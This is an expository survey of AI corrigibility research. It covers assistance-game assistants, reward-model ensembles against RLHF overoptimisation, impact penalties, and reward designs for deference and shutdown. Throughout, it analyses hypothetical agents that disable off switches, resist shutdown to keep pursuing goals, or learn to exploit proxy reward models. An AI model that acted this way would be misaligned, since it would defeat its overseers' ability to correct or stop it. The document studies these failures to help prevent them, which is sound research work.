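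Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a cell should hold stone, a 10% chance that it should hold wood and a 30% chance that it should stay empty. Placing stone is worth 1 if stone is right, 0 if the cell needs another kind of block and −1 if it should be empty. That averages to 0.3, so the assistant places the stone. If the chances were 40% for stone and 50% for an empty cell, the average would be −0.1, and the assistant would do better to leave the cell alone.

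The assistant uses a neural network to predict from the game's history how likely each cell is to hold each kind of block, which comes to 11,000 probabilities. Since the reward is a sum over cells, these are enough to calculate the expected reward of the next action without listing 10^400 houses.

The network also predicts the human's next action. The assistant uses both predictions in a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. The search simulates an action by the assistant and a likely response from the human, adds both to the history, and predicts the house again. It repeats this many times and favours the actions with the best average results. Because the simulated responses change the prediction of the house, the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting. Like the robot in the off-switch game, this assistant maximises expected value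 and isn't averse to risk.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network in simulated games. They had the blueprint for each game, so they could correct the network's guesses directly, but nobody has such blueprints for most of what people want.

### What the assistant learned

They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that reinforces behaviour that earned reward and doesn't predict the goal separately. The table shows the results with a simulated human on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training.

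| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The PPO assistant built almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. The human's actions contained enough information for AssistanceZero to build a quarter of the house, so the PPO assistant's inactivity was not caution, though it might look like it. A version of AssistanceZero that could not remember the human's actions was no help at all.

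One way to get the PPO assistant to build more was to reward it only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from placing blocks and placing them itself. With a shared reward, it gains nothing by taking over work that the human would have done just as well.

The final assistant was trained with a simulated human that combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 games. Simulated humans that only planned for reward were poor substitutes for real players. One that approximated the noisily rational human had finished 99% of the house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real players. Assistants trained with these simulated humans performed worst, which fits the earlier finding that the wrong model of human error can do more harm than the errors themselves.

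In the main test, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

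AssistanceZero's response to corrections impressed participants. When it had built a wall too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a wall needs a fourth row and has laid eight blocks there. The human then breaks one. There is a 60% chance she would do this if the row were wrong, and a 2% chance if it were right. The probability that the row is wrong therefore rises from 20% to 88%, and breaking each of the other seven blocks is worth about 0.76 on average.

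But if the assistant had been 99.9% sure of the fourth row, the same correction would raise its chance of being wrong to only about 3%, and it would do better to put the block back. The assistant treats corrections as evidence, so it may reject one if it is confident enough.

The study therefore gives some evidence that a trained assistant can learn from correction, though this evidence comes from participants' comments, not a measurement. It doesn't test shutdown, because the human had no off switch. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant never faced an objective that its training had left out, like the family's orchard.

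### Reading one move as a signal

AssistanceZero learns gradually over a long game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a class of assistance games in which a robot can identify the human's goal from a single action.

In their example, the human and the robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the human going first. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

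Suppose the robot assigns a 25% probability to her wanting the wide shape, and assumes that she builds as if she were alone. She would then place her block at the side if she wanted the wide shape, and would be equally likely to place it at the side or on top if she wanted the tall one. When she places it at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises only to 40%, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places hers on top, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape, so she can't get the wide shape with either move.

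In general, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape from b to 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. Assuming she is more rational doesn't raise this limit, because both placements are equally good for someone building the tall shape alone.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that she chooses her block with the robot's response in mind. It calculates what each placement would be worth to her if her partner were the first robot but sometimes chose the worse option. With moderate noise of this kind, the values are as follows.

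| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A fully rational human who reasons this way places her block at the side only if she wants the wide shape. The robot can then identify her goal with certainty after one action, and it completes the right shape in both cases. The method is guaranteed to work only if each goal has its own signal and she loses nothing by sending it.

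Real people may not know that their first block is a signal. If the human builds as if she were alone, she will sometimes start the tall shape with a block at the side, and the robot will wrongly become certain that she wants the wide one. With the 25% prior, the pair then earns 1.25 on average, compared with 1.5 for the first robot and 2 if she knows the convention. The new method therefore does better if more than a third of users know the convention. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to such concerns by arguing that their robot is still more responsive to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. They tested the robot only in simulation.

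They call the robot corrigible because the human can steer it to any goal on its list. This differs from accepting shutdown, and the robot achieves it by resolving its uncertainty as fast as possible. The method also has to check every goal on the list, which would be impossible if the list contained 10^400 houses.

### Several reward models for one language model

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is thus a learned proxy reward. If the language model optimises it for too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

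One remedy is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the models' scores.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flashy | 4, 4, 4, 4, −2 | 2.8 | −2 | −0.1 |

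Averaging the scores selects the flashy answer, even though one model gives it a low score. The other two rules select the plain answer. Using the lowest score is worst-case planning with five trained models instead of the reward functions the Lavaland robot sampled. It has the same weakness as a small sample, because all five models may give a flawed answer a high score.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, and in some tests they reversed a quarter of its preferences to imitate disagreement between people. Their five smaller models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting points. In one set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, while the average did when some preferences were reversed.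 In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found ensembles less effective. They used preferences from real people and built reward models on five language models they had trained from scratch. Ensembles built on different base models were more robust than ensembles built on the same one, and both were better than a single reward model. But the lowest-score rule did worse than the alternatives, and no ensemble eliminated the problem.

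Eisenstein and colleagues also had to solve a version of the reference-point problem. Human comparisons determine only the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers, so adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 2. The lowest scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, so the rule picks A. If the first model's scores were both 10 higher, the lowest scores would be 1 for A and 2 for B, and the rule would pick B. They prevented this by training each model to keep its scores centred on zero.

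### How cautious the combined score should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are special or approximate cases of one formula,

combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A large β gives the average and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β gives the same result as the formula if the scores follow a bell curve.

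Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 2, and the other two give it −2.

| β | Formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives the answer a far lower score than any of the ten models did. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models' scores could produce such a low score. They didn't test the formula on a language model.

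Too much caution also has drawbacks in practice. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), penalising disagreement between the reward models eliminated the overoptimisation that remained when the language model was trained on their average score. But the paper suggests that the penalty may also have kept the language model from trying good but unfamiliar answers, much as the Lavaland robot would avoid a pot of gold.

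All these rules depend on how well the disagreement tracks real errors. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble, and found that none was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered most. Methods that added a small scoring component to a fixed language model did much better if that model had already been trained to judge answers. The gains shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The paper didn't test whether better uncertainty estimates led to better language models.

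Ensembles also take a lot of computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) therefore trains a single reward model to estimate its own uncertainty. People may judge an answer differently even when the reward models all give it the same score, so *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also lowers the reward where three simulated annotators disagree.

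### Errors that every model shares

Suppose all five reward models score a padded answer 4, while people would score it 1. The average and the lowest score are both 4 and the variance is zero, so every rule overrates the answer by 3. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this kind of shared error in their ensembles, which led to summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too wordy when the goal was general quality, and to assistants that overused formulaic answers.

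Models from different developers can fail together too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school-level maths problems. That model and three others, all from different developers, judged its solutions, and the reward was their average confidence that a solution was right. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment used only the average, so it doesn't show whether a cautious rule would have delayed the decline.

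*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why averaging reward models helps. If the averaged reward is close to the true reward on the original language model's answers, gains in the averaged reward carry over to the true one. Averaging brings the two closer by cancelling errors that differ between reward models, but it doesn't remove errors the models share.

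Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of extra models. If J models make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2.

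The damage grows as the language model searches through more answers, because the search picks out those the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, when the ensemble picks the best of K answers, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, leaving out any error that affects all answers to a prompt equally. Here v measures the spread of the ensemble's error. For five models whose individual errors have a variance of 1, the limit at K = 1,000 is about 1.7 if the errors are independent and 2.9 if their correlation is 0.5.

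Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If the true quality of the padded answer were 4 instead of 1, and the models made no error, all five scores would be unchanged. Somebody has to check the answers by other means. A single check may not be enough, because its mistakes look just like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks whose errors are independent, such as a program that can verify the answer and a judge that had no part in the ensemble. The quicksand posed the same problem, because it looked safe under every reward function the robot considered. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, just as adding more weights on the same colours wouldn't solve it for the robot.

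### Where the uncertainty ends up

An ensemble of reward models can make a language model's training more conservative without making the language model uncertain about its objective. Whichever rule the developers use to combine the scores, they train the language model to maximise a single score for each answer. One reward model that gave the same scores would produce the same behaviour, as with the Lavaland planner that assumed the worst at each step. The language model may learn to avoid answers that the reward models disagreed about, but this gives it no reason to ask a person which reward model was right.

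The building assistant acts on its own uncertainty and changes its plans in response to what its partner does, but it works in only one game, towards goals of a known kind. Neither the assistant nor the ensembles show that a deployed general-purpose model defers to people because it is uncertain about its objective. If such a model asks a question or stops when told to, it may do so simply because its developers rewarded that behaviour.

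Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to bring the two approaches closer together. Developers could have one language model play the user, with a task description hidden from the assistant, while the assistant tries to help over a whole conversation. Another language model, which can see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the reward wouldn't depend on the user's approval. They haven't built this system. Its judge would still be a learned proxy, and if it overrated padded answers, the assistant would learn to pad its answers even if it asked clarifying questions.

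## Caution and shutdown without uncertainty about the objective

A language model may stop when told to because its developers rewarded stopping, even if it is sure what they want. Some researchers have built caution or deference directly into an agent's reward function. If their designs work, uncertainty about the objective is only one of several ways to produce caution or deference.

### A penalty for changing what is possible

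Damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once. A broken machine, for example, is a setback for everyone who needed it, whatever they wanted to make. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) concluded that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows what that is. They call their method attainable utility preservation.

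The designer supplies a primary reward function R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per step. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

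The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where the scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is. It never actually pursues the auxiliary goals.

Suppose the coffee robot can deliver the coffee by walking around the vase, which is worth 0.9, or by knocking it over, which is faster and worth 1. It has three auxiliary goals, with these attainable values:

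| Action | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk around the vase | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Knock the vase over | 0 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

The scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, walking around the vase scores 0.9 − 0.67 × 1/20, or about 0.87, and knocking it over scores about 0.77, so the robot walks around it. If λ is below one third, the robot knocks the vase over, and if λ is above 18, it stays where it is and doesn't get the coffee.

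### Why disabling a switch counts as a large change

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. In one, the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner. In another, a person paced across the agent's path. A third had an off switch that would end the episode after two steps unless the agent disabled it. The goal was too far away to reach in two steps, so the best outcome, leaving the switch alone, meant giving up the reward.

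With 30 random auxiliary goals, the full method produced the best outcome in all five worlds. An ordinary agent with no penalty pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the switch.

An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so all its attainable values are zero. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch raises them all and incurs a large penalty. The penalty deters the agent from disabling the switch only because it counts gains as well as losses. When the researchers penalised only losses, the agent disabled the switch, because staying on didn't reduce its ability to achieve any goal. Counting losses also gives the agent a reason not to switch itself off needlessly.

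The comparison must also cover enough future steps. For example, a single auxiliary goal might give 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, the attainable value is 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it does nothing for one step, the attainable value is 249, because an agent pursuing this goal could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1. If the agent instead compares idling after disabling the switch with idling throughout, the difference is close to 250, because it is on in the first case and off in the second.

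The worlds with the crate and the person didn't distinguish between versions of the method, but the other three did.

| Version | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't undo its own work | Doesn't interfere with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes |
| Looks only one step ahead | no | yes | yes |
| Penalises only losses | no | yes | yes |
| Compares with the starting state | no | yes | no |
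| Compares with never having acted | yes | no | yes |

The last two rows show that the agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline, as worst-case planning depended on its reference point. An agent that compares everything with the starting state counts other people's activity as change, and in the test it stopped a pallet on its way to a person. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it had never acted earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. The full method avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

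In the off-switch world, shutdown was scheduled whatever the agent did. But an owner who presses the switch only when she dislikes something would not shut down an idle robot. Disabling her switch would then incur a large penalty only if the calculation of the robot's attainable values included the possibility that she would stop it from pursuing the auxiliary goals.

The robot in the off-switch game waits because the human would press the switch if the action were bad. This agent accepts shutdown because disabling the switch would change its abilities, which the penalty discourages. It would also let lightning switch it off, since disabling a lightning-operated switch would change its abilities just as much. The agent doesn't depend on the human's judgement, but it also has no reason to ask for it.

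### A single auxiliary goal

Each gridworld had only a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life that has billions of states. Cells in a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward function ignored.

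They used just one auxiliary goal. To create it, they let the agent wander at random, trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. Depending on the task, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% as much disturbance as an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. It matched or exceeded that agent's reward on three of the four tasks and fell short on the fourth.

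The goal was arbitrary, but unlike those in the gridworlds, it was not drawn uniformly at random. When Turner and colleagues replaced the compressed number with a random projection of the observations, side effects fell by 48% on one task but only slightly on the other three. They suspect that one goal can be enough because destroying things reduces how well the agent could achieve most goals. With a large enough penalty weight λ, the agent stopped moving altogether. These tests did not include an off switch.

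### Whether the auxiliary goals are uncertainty under another name

The auxiliary goals could be a rough sample of what the designer might have meant. Turner and colleagues want the agent to preserve its ability to optimise the unknown correct objective, and they say that λ loosely expresses how far the designer thinks R may be wrong. The average of the attainable values is what an uncertain agent could expect to achieve if each auxiliary goal were equally likely to be the true one and somebody were about to tell it which. That agent would be careful with the vase, as the desk robot was careful with the papers when its owner was due back the next day.

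But the uncertainty can be read as the designer's alone, because the agent maximises one fixed function, the primary reward minus the penalty. It assigns no probabilities to the auxiliary goals and never updates on evidence about them, and the true objective need not be among them. In SafeLife there was only one auxiliary goal, which is hard to describe as a distribution over objectives.

The agent's response to the off switch helps decide between the readings. An agent that expected to learn which goal was the true one would resist shutdown, since it can't achieve any of them when it is off. The garden robot that wanted to find out what the family liked resisted shutdown for the same reason. The agent with the full penalty accepts shutdown because it is penalized for gains in its own abilities, and uncertainty about which goal is right gives no reason to penalize them. Turner and colleagues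 instead justify penalizing gains because people must remain able to correct the agent. Uncertainty can therefore explain why the agent is careful with the vase, but not why it accepts shutdown.

### Setting the size of the penalty

With the original method, the designer has to guess λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it as the agent works. They also replace the attainable values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for a safe baseline action, such as doing nothing. The agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility minus λ times the penalty.

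After each decision, the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates

λ ← λ + η × (ℓ − α),

where α is the average loss the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore cancels the effect of 19 harmless actions.

The guarantee rests on a threshold, λ*, above which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility and the agent always chooses the baseline. The baseline has no loss by assumption, so λ can never rise more than one step beyond λ*. The total loss can't run far ahead of the target without pushing λ past that limit. After n decisions, the average loss is therefore at most

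α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting value. If λ* = 2 and λ₀ = 0, the limit is 26% after 100 decisions and about 7% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary has chosen.

The proof assumes that the agent observes its losses and that every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty. If all the overseers score a harmful action the same as the baseline, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will prevent it. Overman and Bayati extend the result to noisy and delayed observations, but they note that a limit on the long-run rate is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The rule also relaxes after every harmless action, so a long safe period makes the agent less cautious. This is reasonable for mistakes people can correct, but not if a single violation disables the off switch.

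### Putting deference above the task

Nayebi gives the agent a direct reason to defer. His agent computes a weighted sum of five scores, with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅.

| Score | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 110 |
| Access to the switch | Minus any change in the chance that the off switch works | 70 |
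| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise | 60 |
| Low impact | Minus a version of the attainable-utility penalty, from −1 to 0 | 50 |
| Task reward | Between −B and B | 1 |

The weights must also be far enough apart:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + B × α₅,

α₄ > 2B × α₅ / c,

where c is the smallest low-impact penalty that the ranking has to enforce. The example weights satisfy these conditions for B = 20 and c = 1.

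Nayebi's Theorem 1 concerns a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, extended to let the assistant send messages. It states that an optimal assistant always waits for the human, leaves the switch working, says only true things and minimizes its impact. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can.

Suppose the desk robot is certain that the papers are rubbish, but its owner always says "stop". Waiting loses 10 in task reward and gains 220 in the deference score. It doesn't affect the switch, and the scores for truthfulness, impact and the task can't differ by more than 210 in total between any two choices. The robot therefore waits, even though it has no doubt about the papers and expects her to be wrong. For the same reason, the self-driving car would now obey the toddler.

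This robot asks about everything, so it would be as annoying as Freedman and Gleave's household robot. Letting the assistant send messages removes one disadvantage of constant asking. In the File Deletion Game, always asking became the best policy once the assistant could say which code it had. The task reward gives Nayebi's assistant a reason to share such information.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can leave people worse off, and that an agent can benefit them without being corrigible. To show that his agent does no harm on average, he assumes that the human presses the switch whenever the action looks worse to her than stopping, and that stopping is acceptable. With the ranking, the agent can decide to wait without an accurate model of the human, but the benefit of waiting still depends on her judgement.

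In practice, developers would have to train the scores. Nayebi suggests measuring deference in a language model by the probability it assigns to stopping. He proves that small errors in the combined score lead to a small chance of failure. With the example weights and perfect planning, an error of at most 0.1 keeps that chance below about 9%, but with an error of 1.1 the upper bound on that chance exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The error has to stay small in every situation, including those unlike anything in the training data. A learned deference score could therefore fail as Alice's proxy did when the robot reached the lava.

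The theorem for many rounds has a much stricter condition. An agent could break a rule now in order to collect higher scores in every later round, so the gaps between the weights must exceed anything it could gain that way. The relevant gap for the low-impact score is less than α₄, and it must be larger than

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B × α₅) × γ / (1 − γ).

The sum in brackets is an upper limit on the absolute value of one round's total score. It is more than 4 × α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward two rounds away would then count for less than 1/81 as much as an immediate one, compared with about 99% in the gridworlds, where γ = 0.996. At such a low γ, Nayebi's limit on the chance of failure also grows at least ninefold with each extra round. The guarantee therefore applies only to extremely short-sighted agents,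 which excludes the kind of long-lived robot Yudkowsky worries about.

Nayebi also considers attackers who rewrite the agent's scores. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether a modified agent will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### The case that uncertainty is necessary

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a robot whose only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences. It proves that, as in the off-switch game, this robot never defers if it is certain which option she prefers and she might fail to choose it. The proof covers both a human whose choices are randomly noisy and one who can't tell apart options of similar value. Such a robot therefore needs uncertainty to defer to a fallible human. The result is compatible with Nayebi's, despite appearing to contradict it,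 because Nayebi's robot has a separate reason to wait and the proof doesn't apply to it.

The paper also answers objections like Neth's. It accepts that exact Bayesian updating is intractable but argues that an approximate account of uncertainty is better than none. It leaves open how to ensure that an AI system keeps updating its beliefs as it should.

Uncertainty is not sufficient to ensure deference, however, because a person's preferences may be incomplete. Suppose that binning the papers is 10 units better for the owner's tidiness and 8 units worse for her records, and she has no fixed way to trade one against the other. When she has to choose, she gives tidiness a weight that averages 0.5 but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1, and she gives her records the remaining weight. She bins the papers whenever the weight on tidiness is above 8/18, which happens about 71%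 of the time. A robot that assumes she has fixed preferences will conclude that she chooses wrongly 29% of the time, so it will be less willing to defer to her. If binning the papers were better on both counts, she would choose it every time.

The paper's remedy is to let the human answer that she can't compare the options, and to have the robot learn a separate utility function for each thing she cares about. One option then beats another only if it is better by a suitable standard across all of these functions. If the human makes no mistakes, no other option ever beats deferring. This doesn't guarantee that deferring is the best choice, since the robot may also find the options incomparable. If she makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty still has a better option than deferring.

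A bonus for obedience does not guarantee that a robot will shut down when told to. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 50 for following a person's instruction to shut down or stay on, and 10 for each job it completes. If told to shut down, it will do so when three jobs remain, because they are worth only 30, but not when six remain, because they are worth 60. Any finite bonus fails once there are enough jobs. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 0, so the robot would have no reason to prefer a good job to a bad one.

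The paper therefore ranks the two considerations. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the jobs only to break ties. Utilities of this kind are called non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lower good can equal the higher one. This explains why Nayebi's finite weights work in a single round but need such a strict condition over many rounds.

The paper recommends building this ranking in, because a robot might learn it wrongly from examples of what people prefer. If the examples don't record whether the human had asked for shutdown, and in most of them she wanted the robot to stay on, the robot will learn that staying on is better and may block a shutdown she has ordered. Building the ranking in is close to the hard-wired obedience that Carey studied. As in Nayebi's design, the robot obeys the instruction because of the ranking, even if it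 is certain about everything else. In the paper's own model, uncertainty explains why the robot consults the human about the jobs, but not why it shuts down.

A strict ranking is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. The paper gives the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and is told to fetch coffee by car. Every drive has some chance of killing somebody, so the robot never sets out. The authors think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as a pilot does when ready to take over from an autopilot. They also assume that the human makes no mistakes about the shutdown instruction. But a robot might not be certain that it will hear the instruction or be able to carry it out. If it ranked the probability of obeying above all its jobs, it would abandon every job if doing so raised that probability by even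 one in a million.
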